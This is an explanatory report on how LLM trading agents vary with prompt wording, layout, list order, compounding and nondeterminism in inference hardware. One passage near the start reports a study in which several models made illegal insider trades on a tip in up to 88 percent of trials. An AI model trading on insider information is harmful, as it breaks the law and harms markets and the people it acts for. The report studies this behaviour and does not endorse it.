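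Claude Sonnet 4 and the two GPT models refused to trade on the tip in every version. The other four varied widely, and for three of them the share of trials with an illegal trade ranged from 0 percent in one version to between 70 and 88 percent in another. Llama's behaviour depended heavily on the name of the company the prompt said it worked for. It made an illegal trade in 43 percent of trials for "Meridian Partners", 53 percent for "Granite Capital", 77 percent for "WhiteStone Inc" and 88 percent for "Phoenix Asset Management".

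Unlike the ECB test, this one had enough repeats to rule out sampling randomness as the explanation. With 300 trials, the standard error of a percentage is at most about 3 points, far below the 45-point gap between two company names. Results also varied much less across six 300-trial runs of the original scenario than across the altered versions.

Changes to wording and grammar had the largest average effect across the four unstable models, ahead of changes to names or formatting. The wording and grammar changes also altered the most text. Formatting changes had a statistically significant effect on all four models, and every type of edit had a statistically significant effect on Llama and DeepSeek.

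Some of the rewrites changed minor facts as well as words. In one, the stock's loss grew from 7 to 8 percent and the merger became an acquisition. Such differences would hardly justify a different decision about insider trading. The original scenario, which other researchers had published earlier, led to more illegal trades than the altered versions did on average. The models may have seen the published text in training. If so, the original wording was not a neutral baseline, and testing only that version would have overestimated how often these models break the law.

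The steady refusals of Claude and GPT fit the arithmetic in the first section, since small shifts in the logits cannot change the outcome when one action is far ahead of the others. But a refusal to break the law is weak evidence of how the same models choose between two legal trades that look about equally attractive.

### Stock picks and portfolio advice

Chon, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Multifaceted variability in LLM-driven stock recommendations*, separated three sources of variation in the stocks that ChatGPT and Claude recommend through their APIs: repeating the same query, rephrasing it without changing its intent, and altering the system prompt. All three had statistically significant effects, but significance doesn't show that an effect is large, and a change of system prompt may be a legitimate change of strategy. The researchers suggest choosing only stocks that come up frequently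 across identical and rephrased queries, a form of averaging over paraphrases. Portfolios built from the recommendations struggled to beat the market consistently after adjusting for risk.

In *The Hidden Beta in LLM Recommendations*, Brassart and Edelstein ran a smaller experiment on two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models had to choose between two of five assets: US shares, US Treasury notes, the dollar, copper and emerging-market shares. Each asset came with an invented Sharpe ratio and a short narrative, which sometimes favored different assets. The models followed the Sharpe ratio in 90 percent of cases when the prompt framed the task as a committee note, and the narrative in 63.5 percent when it framed the task as a risk memo.

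Brassart and Edelstein put the difference at about 30 percent. It would be more than 50 percentage points if every choice followed either the ratio or the narrative, so the two figures may not be calculated on the same basis. Whether a model should treat a committee note and a risk memo alike is also debatable. Brassart and Edelstein work for Hafnium, which specializes in studying this kind of sensitivity and so has a commercial interest in the result. Their article was a guest contribution on an industry news site.

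Bakshi and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. They rewrote their prompt in three ways for the first 100 households. One version told the model to act in the client's best interest, one had the client describe themselves in the first person, and one asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash instead of a single percentage. The table shows the average change in the recommended stock allocation when the model received a household's 2009 answer instead of its 2007 answer, including households whose answer stayed the same. The last column gives the lowest and highest results among the three rewordings.

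| Model | Original wording | Three rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11.8 points | 11.8–13.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.3 | 12.9–14.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.6 | 15.6–16.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17.4 | 16.8–18.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.2 | 16.9–18.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.1 | 16.8–17.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 18.2 | 19.2–20.5 |

No rewording changed a model's response to a change in the client's answer by more than 2.5 points, and only five of the 21 differences were statistically distinguishable from zero. This is encouraging, but the test is narrow because it compares only how far the advice moves, not the advice itself. A rewording that raised every recommendation by ten points would not show up in the table.

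The answers were also percentages, so results from advice questions probably understate the effect of wording on modules that return a single action. Rewording that shifts a recommendation from 49 to 51 percent stocks changes the percentage only slightly, but it might reverse the decision of a module that must choose between BUY and SELL.

### Layout and list order

The software turns a prompt's instructions, tables, headings and line breaks into one sequence of tokens, and the logits for the next token depend on which tokens came before and in what order. Changing the layout or the order of the facts therefore changes the LLM's input, just as rewording a sentence does.

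In Nof1's trading contest, early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest, and several models read it backwards, even though the prompts explained the order. For stock XYZ, whose last five closes rose from $101.20 to $104.10, this mistake would turn a 2.9 percent gain into a 2.8 percent loss. Listing the data from oldest to newest fixed the error. In another test, models' forecasts became more pessimistic when researchers showed them a stock's history as prices instead of returns.

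The order of the options can also influence the choice. Brassart and Edelstein swapped the two assets in their question, for example from "SPX or Copper" to "Copper or SPX" (SPX is the S&P 500 index of US shares). They report that the models favoured whichever came first in 15 percent of cases, with a stronger effect for GPT-5.5 and only 5 percent for Opus 4.7. They give no figures for repeats of an unchanged prompt, so sampling could account for some of this. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025), researchers turned sampling off and tested general recommendation tasks, where a model ranks items for a user. The quality of the rankings still varied when they reordered the candidates, changed the length of the user's history or slightly edited the prompt.

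The coins listed in a prompt also influence what the agents trade. In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, the prompt showed nine coins: the top three by gain, by loss and by trading volume. These made up 46.5 percent of the agents' new positions, compared with 8.9 percent if the agents had picked at random. The preference held for every type of strategy and every prompt template. Trading dropped sharply between the third- and fourth-ranked coins, which were otherwise similar, and this is strong evidence that the list caused the preference. Shortening such a list to save tokens therefore changes what the agents trade.

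Text left over from earlier calls can influence a decision as much as current instructions do. One agent in this fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and still cited it three weeks later.

### Sliders, text and software in two fleets

Owners in both of Barton's fleets could control their agents by writing a strategy in their own words and by setting five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk tolerance, trade size, holding style and diversification. Barton and colleagues conclude that the sliders, the displayed lists and the software that handled orders shaped behaviour more than anything the owners wrote.

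Leverage in the second fleet is their main example. An agent with 5 times leverage holds a position worth five times the money it put up, so a 10 percent fall in price costs it half that money. Each step up the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, or 1.7 more from the lowest setting to the highest. Market conditions had almost no effect. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the coin was, and median leverage was 5.0 in every group, although the most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest.

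Written instructions worked when they were specific. When an owner specified leverage in the strategy text, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. In the first fleet, owners who gave concrete, numerical instructions were profitable 4.2 times as often as the median owner, though these owners may also differ in other ways.

When the text and the sliders conflicted, the sliders set the limits in the first fleet, but strategy text routinely overrode the activity slider in the second. In the first fleet, agents on the lowest activity setting whose owners insisted on trading did so in 3.95 percent of calls, compared with 1.51 percent for the others, but the slider still kept their activity low. In the second fleet, agents traded far more often than their settings implied. Owners could not have predicted from the controls alone whether the text or the slider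 would prevail.

The researchers also tried to reduce risk by having the prompt require the model to calculate and state how far the price would have to move before the exchange closed its position at a loss (liquidation). Agents did so in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, but took positions of the same size anyway. Liquidation was more common when they stated the figure, at 5.8 percent of cases compared with 1.2 percent when they did not. Barton and colleagues think that stating it was a sign of aggressive intent rather than a cause of the losses.

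A simple rule in the software did better. When the researchers recalculated past positions with an automatic exit at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain, the average result improved by 0.39 percentage points per position. However, the positions still lost money on average under every exit rule they tried.

The conclusion about text is broader than the evidence supports. Differences between agents explained 60 percent of the variation in leverage, but those differences include each owner's written strategy, so some of that 60 percent may come from text. The researchers describe the list cut-off as the only clean causal result in their record. The other comparisons are mostly observational, and an owner who sets the risk slider to 5 probably also writes a bolder strategy.

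Live results are also too noisy to reveal small effects of wording. Agents with identical prompt templates ended up about $3,500 apart, and the team treats any smaller difference between templates as noise. None of its six templates was reliably profitable.

Replaying recorded situations removes much of this noise because every model sees the same market. The team gave 416 recorded situations from seven days to Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models, and measured how far each decision fell short of the best achievable result. The average shortfall was between 2.63 and 2.64 percentage points for all three models, and the differences were not statistically significant. The replays cost $8.25 with Qwen 3.7 Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5.

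The models differed much more in consistency. As the previous section reported, Claude Fable 5 changed its trade far less often than the Qwen models when the team repeated each situation. The changes did not make the results worse. The team notes that several trades can fit the same loosely worded strategy, so a different choice is not necessarily a mistake. But the models' picks were also no better than random, as their average rank was between the 49th and 51st percentile of the available options. Switching between random picks loses no money on average, whereas a module with real skill could lose money by abandoning its best choice.

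The replays repeated an unchanged prompt, so they measured the effect of sampling at temperature 0.6, not sensitivity to wording. The two are probably related. A model that often changes its choice when resampled has several options with similar probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a small edit can reverse the decision when the top options are nearly tied, as it did for BUY and HOLD in the first section. If the two are related, the Qwen models should react more to rewording than Claude Fable 5 does. The team could test this by running the same 416 situations with paraphrased strategies.

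## Why do small differences grow over a series of trades?

Two runs of the same trading agent can differ at first by a single word and end the year with very different account balances. The changed word alters the rest of the model's answer, which alters the position described in the next prompt. The changed position also alters the amount on which later gains and losses compound.

### From one token to a different action

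An LLM picks each new token based on the text before it, including its own earlier output, so once two answers differ in one token, the model continues each from a different text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model adds one token at a time to its context. In the outer loop, software turns the finished answer into an action that has some effect outside the model, and the result goes into the next prompt. A changed token may only alter the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can alter an agent's database query or order.

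The largest measurements come from coding agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models from 2025 on 500 software-repair tasks, repeating each task ten times for every combination of model, temperature and agent software, for 60,000 runs in all. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature to 0 only delayed this to token 56.

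In one task, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The researchers chose this example to illustrate how a small difference can grow, and the two runs also differed in many later tokens, so it does not prove that one word decided the outcome.

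Differences in the model's text matter less in trading answers, because many different arguments end in BUY. The differences between those arguments are lost when the software reads only the action, but they carry over if the system copies the model's stated reason into a later prompt.

### From one action to the next prompt

A different action changes the account shown in later prompts. In the XYZ example from the first section, the run that bought has an average cost of $100.50 a share, and a run that held has an average cost of $98.50. If the price then falls to $99.50, the first run's prompt shows a loss of $1 a share and the second's shows a gain of $1 a share, although the market is the same.

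Small differences between early trades could affect later ones because LLMs seem to react to purchase prices. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, simulated traders for which an LLM chose whether to buy or sell and fixed rules set the price and quantity. The LLM's choices depended on reference points such as the purchase price or a past peak. The simulated market was path-dependent, meaning that its behaviour depended on the path prices had taken as well as their current level.

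Real accounts show a similar pattern, though the cause is less certain. In the first fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, every agent used the same model, yet 92.9 percent of trades fell in five-minute windows in which some agents bought a coin and others sold it. The group's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), attributes this to the agents' different settings, strategies and inherited positions, but does not separate the effects of the three.

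In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of earlier holdings in simulated replays of a stock-trading system. Fixed rules picked ten stocks by their recent returns (momentum), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored company news and the economy. The scores could change how much of a stock the system held, but not whether it picked the stock that day. A later version of the rules let a stock the system already owned keep its place if it ranked in the top fifteen.

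Giving the scores more weight changed the list of selected stocks on nine days, all within the 15 trading days when the top-fifteen rule applied. Scores could affect the list only through earlier holdings, so small changes in position sizes must have altered later selections. The difference here came from a changed setting, but a random change in a score could affect later selections in the same way.

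An agent's stored memory can also make differences grow. In *LiveMACE*, an agent running Grok 4.20 retrieved two rules from memory in favor of a small bitcoin position, and kept about 20 percent of its account in bitcoin. Three days later the account held $10,106.63, which was $221.93 more than the account of an otherwise identical agent without memory. Each agent ran only once, so ordinary run-to-run variation could also explain the gap.

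### The odds of matching for a year

If two runs agree on each day with probability p, independently of other days, the probability that they match on all n days is

$$P = p^n$$

A year has about 252 trading days. If two runs agree on any given day with probability p = 0.99, they match all year about 8 percent of the time, and at p = 0.999 about 78 percent. An even chance of matching all year requires a daily agreement rate of about 99.7 percent. Two GPT-5.2 runs in the bitcoin test seem to have agreed on roughly 80 percent of days, and at that rate the chance that they have matched every day so far falls below one half on the fourth day.

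In practice, runs disagree mostly on days when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose a model always makes the same choice on 247 of 252 trading days, and two runs have a 50 percent chance of agreeing on each of the other five. The runs still agree on 99 percent of days on average, but they have only about a 3 percent chance (1 in 32) of matching all year.

A difference in position between two runs does not always last. Under the all-or-nothing rule of the bitcoin test, any day on which both runs answer BUY, or both answer SELL, returns them to the same position. If the runs give the same answers after they diverge, and the model answers BUY or SELL on a fifth of days, the difference in position lasts five days on average, but the difference in money remains.

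### Four days of returns

Suppose an asset returns +2, −5, +4 and +3 percent on four days. Two runs start with $100, and each holds the asset on only two of the days.

| Day | Asset | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | Invested: $102.0 | Invested: $102.0 |
| 2 | −5% | Cash: $102.0 | Invested: $96.9 |
| 3 | +4% | Cash: $102.0 | Cash: $96.9 |
| 4 | +3% | Invested: $105.1 | Cash: $96.9 |

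The runs hold different positions on only two days, and they end $8.20 apart. An account that stayed invested throughout would have $103.8.

If both runs then hold the asset through a 10 percent rise, they reach $115.6 and $106.6. The gap grows to $9.00, but A still has 8.4 percent more than B. Compounding therefore preserves the percentage difference, while the dollar gap scales with the account. The percentage difference changes only if the runs take different positions again, which may narrow it as easily as widen it.

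If the run that benefits each day is random, the typical gap between two runs' returns grows with the square root of the number of days on which their positions differ. For an asset whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, the typical gap is about 12.5 percentage points after 25 days on which one run is fully invested and the other holds cash, and about 25 points after 100 such days.

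### Explanations from the bitcoin test

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the bitcoin test, blame the instability partly on LLMs' lack of memory. A model keeps no record of earlier calls unless software puts one in the prompt, so it makes each day's decision separately and may sell on Tuesday what it bought on Monday. This could explain reversals within one run, but not why two runs differ on the same day, because a model without memory that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would produce identical runs. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the team's claim that an early difference cascades into later decisions, because a model cannot react to earlier actions that are not in its prompt.

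Adding past actions to the prompt would test the explanation directly. Zhang and colleagues write that rapid reversals persisted even when prompts included earlier actions, minimum holding periods or waiting times after a trade. They refer to an appendix for the details, but the experiments there vary only the model, the run and the temperature, so there are no figures for the altered prompts to support the claim.

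Other records suggest that a stored plan can help. Claude held its bitcoin trade in Alpha Arena through 443 calls while the prompt repeated its exit plan. Barton and colleagues examined 131 exits from positions with a preset stop and target and found none in which the agent had abandoned the plan. But agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less (a correlation of −0.20), perhaps because losing agents wrote more.

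Zhang and colleagues also point to the forced choice among BUY, HOLD and SELL. Prices and indicators change gradually, but a tiny change near the boundary between two actions can reverse the trade. The researchers did not test this explanation, because every run used the same three actions.

Jia and colleagues provide evidence from a related case. Their software averaged Claude's score for the economy, from 0 to 100, with a score calculated from market data. It kept no cash when the average was 75 or above, 5 percent when it was at least 60 but below 75, 10 percent when it was at least 45 but below 60, and 20 percent when it was below 45. Including Claude's score changed the cash level on 30 of the 66 days when the calculated score was closest to a threshold, and on only one of the other 53 days.

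The same study asked Claude for a shorter reply and compared how much its scores and action labels changed. The scores barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the long and short formats and an average difference of 1.65 points. The action labels agreed on only 51 percent of 117 days, mostly because the short format turned many recommendations to buy gradually into "hold". When the software derived the cash level from the scores, the two formats gave the same level on 110 of the 117 days. Part of this stability came from averaging each score with a calculated score that was the same in both formats, which halved any difference. Still, the forced choice is the best supported of the explanations.

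The remaining explanation, which is conjecture, is that LLMs pick the most reasonable action for each day's data instead of following a policy that weighs fees and long-term profit, and so trade too much or hardly at all. The bitcoin test charged no fees, so it could not show whether the models ignored them. A simple check would be to test the models on the same prices with and without fees in the prompt.

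Zhang and colleagues instead had the models write trading rules as code for software to execute. On 270 of these tasks, the average Sharpe ratio differed by less than 0.008 between temperatures 0 and 0.7. Code can track its own position, apply fixed thresholds and follow one policy, so this change removes all the suspected causes at once. The result therefore does not identify which of them mattered. Averages over hundreds of strategies can also be close even when the individual strategies differ.

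### Where variation enters a longer pipeline

Many trading systems search for news and summarize it before they decide. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measured how variation spreads through a pipeline of this kind. Deep research agents answer a question by repeatedly searching, summarizing the results and reasoning about them. The study divides the variance after each step into two parts:

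$$\mathrm{Var}(X_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[X_{t+1}\mid X_t]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(X_{t+1}\mid X_t)\big]$$

Here X_t is what the agent has established by step t. The first term is propagated variance, which arises because runs reach step t in different states. It would remain even if the agent added no randomness at this step. The second term is intrinsic variance, the new randomness that the step adds.

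The researchers could not calculate these terms directly, so they added randomness in chosen places. They ran a Qwen3 model from 2025 ten times on each of 20 questions. They raised the temperature of one part of the agent (the search queries, the summaries or the reasoning) at one of the first three steps or at all three, while the other parts stayed at temperature 0. The table gives the chance that two runs reached different answers, averaged over the three parts.

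| Where the researchers added randomness | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 51% | 55% |
| Step 2 | 37% | 40% |
| Step 3 | 32% | 35% |
| All three steps | 54% | 56% |

Randomness at step 1 alone caused almost as much variation as randomness at all three steps. Some of the variation in the step 3 row might remain even with every part at temperature 0. Among the parts, randomness in reasoning had the largest effect, averaging 49 percent over all the settings, compared with 45 percent for summaries and 41 percent for search queries. The test used only 20 questions, so this ranking is less certain than the effect of timing.

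Runs also diverged early in other agent studies. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60 percent of first divergences between runs occurred within two steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agreement between runs of a Llama model fell from 38 percent at step 1 to 13 percent at step 3. These figures alone don't show that early steps matter more, because a constant chance of divergence at every step would also put most first divergences near the start. The temperature experiment is stronger evidence because it added the same randomness at different times.

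Zhai and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation in a larger Qwen3 model behind a hosted API. They required summaries and reasoning to follow a fixed structure, and kept only the early search queries that several attempts had in common. Their average measure of variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24 to 36 percent. The fall in variation is 0.22, or about a third, though they report it as a 22 percent reduction.

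In the research tasks, all the steps went toward answering a single question with a fixed answer. In daily trading, new prices replace much of the old information, so an early difference in analysis may fade faster unless it has already changed a position or a stored note.

### What shrinks the differences

The total of many small, separate outcomes can be stable even when the individual outcomes vary a lot. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, DeepSWE-preview solved 53 percent of 500 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 percent in all five. Its total score still had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

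A portfolio of many small positions works the same way. Suppose two runs divide their money into N equal positions and disagree about whether to own each one on a random share d of days. If σ is the standard deviation of an asset's daily return, the typical gap between the accounts after n days is approximately

$$\text{gap} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d\,n}{N}}$$

With σ = 2 percent, d = 0.2 and n = 252, a single position gives a gap of 14.2 percentage points. The middle column of the table shows the formula's results for more positions. The last column assumes instead that on each day of disagreement one run owns every asset and the other owns none, for example because one run exits the whole market as a precaution. It also assumes that the assets' returns have a correlation of 0.3.

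| Equal positions | Separate disagreements | Disagreement about the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 points | 14.2 points |
| 10 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 7.9 |

Diversification therefore helps much less when one changed opinion moves the whole portfolio. A position limit narrows the gap in either case. Capping a single asset at 10 percent of the account cuts the 14.2-point gap to 1.4 points, but it leaves 90 percent in cash and shrinks any profit by the same factor.

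Restricting what the model controls also keeps results close together. Jia and colleagues replayed three versions of their system over the same period in 2026, and the returns were all between 55.5 and 58.7 percent, largely because the LLM had so little influence. One version used no LLM. In the other two, Claude could not choose the stocks, and its news scores never moved a stock's weight by more than 0.09 percentage points.

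Longer holding periods make it more likely that two runs match exactly. If two runs agree on each decision with 99 percent probability, they match all year about 8 percent of the time with daily decisions, 59 percent with weekly decisions and 89 percent with monthly decisions. However, a disagreement in a monthly system lasts for a month. If the agreement rate per decision stays the same, so does the expected number of days on which the runs hold different positions, and the typical gap between them hardly changes.

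Traders often use a tolerance band to keep small changes in a signal from triggering trades. Suppose one run scores a stock at 61 and another at 59. If the rule is to buy above 60 and sell below it, the runs make opposite trades. If the rule is to buy above 65 and sell below 55, both keep what they have. The band has to be wide enough for the signal. *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes that a threshold near the signal's median size produces frequent, noise-driven switching. In *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging* (2026), neural networks with a built-in no-trade band traded less often than an ordinary network at every level of trading costs. Neither study involved an LLM. A band can also preserve a difference, because two runs that already hold different positions will both keep them while their scores stay inside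 the band.

Acting later may reduce returns. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) delayed LLM agents' portfolio choices by several days, and their results became systematically worse. In the replays by Jia and colleagues, however, using each assessment one trading session late raised the return of all three versions.

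## Why can temperature zero still give different answers?

At temperature 0, identical logits give an identical answer, but a hosted model's logits vary slightly between calls with the same prompt. They depend on the server's hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. The differences are usually too small to matter. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, they can change which one the model picks and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

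### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of each calculation. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$$

The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

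Servers commonly run LLMs in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits. Neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in both formats. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

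### From server load to a different token

A GPU, the kind of processor that runs most LLMs, works fastest when it does many calculations at once, so a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The server adds new requests and removes finished ones between tokens, so the batch size can change in the middle of an answer.

The batch size affects the order of the additions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, that adds up rows of four numbers on two processing units. When the batch has only one row, the kernel splits the row so that both units have work. When it has four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. With three significant digits, the row 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 then has two different totals:

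| Rows in the batch | Order of addition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) | 101 |
| 4 | ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100 |

Real kernels add thousands of numbers at a time. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. Each result was the sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each, and some results differed between the two runs by as much as 1,669. Standard kernels are not batch-invariant, which means that a request's numerical result can depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

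The changed totals pass through the model's layers and shift the logits slightly, which can change the word chosen in a near-tie under greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues recorded an example. In one run, the model wrote "know", which had a probability of 49.75 percent against 43.91 percent for "have". Given the same question on a different set-up, it wrote "have", at 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent for "know". These probabilities imply that the gap between the two logits shrank from 0.125 to almost exactly zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single logit rounding the other way could have caused the change.

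Parallel GPU threads are usually not why answers differ at temperature zero, although many explanations blame them. Thousands of threads run at once and finish in an unpredictable order, so a total varies if the GPU adds their results as they arrive. The calculation that produces an LLM's logits usually doesn't add results this way. Its kernels either let one unit finish a whole sum or combine partial sums in a fixed order. Yuan and colleagues give the thread explanation in a paper that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and corrects. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

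A server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same answers. But the batches depend on other customers' traffic, which a customer can neither see nor predict. Servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

Traffic also affects the arithmetic through the cache. A server often stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. This reuse is likely for trading modules, because their prompts usually open with the same standing instructions. When part of the work comes from the cache, the server may group the additions in a token's calculation differently. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vosti*, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. They compared all the logits for the next token with and without reuse, and only 3 of 14 pairs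 matched bit for bit. Across different batch sizes, 177 of 296 pairs matched. Most bit-level mismatches are too small to change the chosen token.

### One thousand answers to the same question

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had at most about an 8 percent chance of matching.

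All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and other differences appeared later. When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The GPU was still running its threads in parallel, so this is strong evidence against the thread explanation.

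The experiment used one prompt and a long, open-ended answer, whereas a trading module needs only an action. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a trading decision. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at temperature 0 on SGLang, another open-source serving program, and varied only the load, running the problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time, or all at once.

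| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Each model's overall accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points between loads. Most changes in the text did not affect the final number.

In the bitcoin test described earlier, the five runs of each model at temperature 0 disagreed on 40 to 96 percent of days, far more often than answers to the mathematics problems changed. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. Each mathematics problem has one correct answer, which these models found about 94 percent of the time, while on many days buying can look about as good as holding. The providers' systems may also have added variation from other sources, such as different types of machines, but the bitcoin test could not separate this from the effect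 of the questions.

### Different GPUs, and more of them

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

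| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The abstract reports "up to 9% variation", but this is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was wider. Much of this variation comes from the short test, since each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500-problem test, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point.

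The two reasoning models varied more on AIME because they write much longer answers, which gives small differences more chances to change the output, and because their two most likely tokens are often close in probability. Their answer lengths on AIME also varied between set-ups, with a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 100 to 200 for the other two models. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, but only 2.2 percent did in FP32.

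Higher precision therefore removes most of the problem without changing the order of addition, but FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. LayerCast, a compromise the researchers also tested, stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

The number of GPUs matters because large models rarely fit on one. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of every layer's weights. Each GPU adds up its part of a sum, and the GPUs then combine their partial totals. Going from one GPU to two can change the order from ((a + b) + c) + d to (a + b) + (c + d), just as a smaller batch did in the earlier example. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the number of GPUs changed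 Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than 4 percent.

Batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee identical output across hardware and batch settings. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered each AIME problem on 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size, with the random seed fixed. With standard kernels, it produced an average of 12 different texts per problem, one for each combination. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.9. Only a further set of kernels, which add numbers in the same tree-shaped order within and between GPUs, produced the same text on all 12 combinations.

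*From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reproducibility in financial AI, includes a similar test on a financial task. Three small open models ran at temperature 0 on one, two or four GPUs, extracting information from 100 invented reports of suspicious transactions. With the number of GPUs fixed, all ten runs gave identical text, but 15 to 18 percent of the outputs differed between one GPU and four.

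Many of these differences were harmless. The names and other details the models extracted overlapped by 96 to 99 percent. On an automatic score for similarity of meaning, where 1 means equivalent, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.99 and the other two models scored 0.88 and 0.89. Extracting a name from a report leaves less room for disagreement than choosing a trade, so the result is weak evidence of how often a trading action would change.

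### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Zhang, Ding and colleagues warn that a tiny numerical change can make the router choose entirely different experts, so a rounding error can grow into a much larger difference.

The evidence that this makes such models less repeatable is mixed. In the test by Xin and colleagues, load changed the text more often for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, than for Llama 3.1 70B, which has no router. But the two models also differ in size and training. A separate set of 26 checks on SGLang compared exact numerical results, and the Llama model failed 9 and the Qwen model 5. Qwen3-235B, which wrote the 80 texts about Feynman, is also a mixture of experts. It gave a single text with batch-invariant kernels, so its router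 added no randomness of its own.

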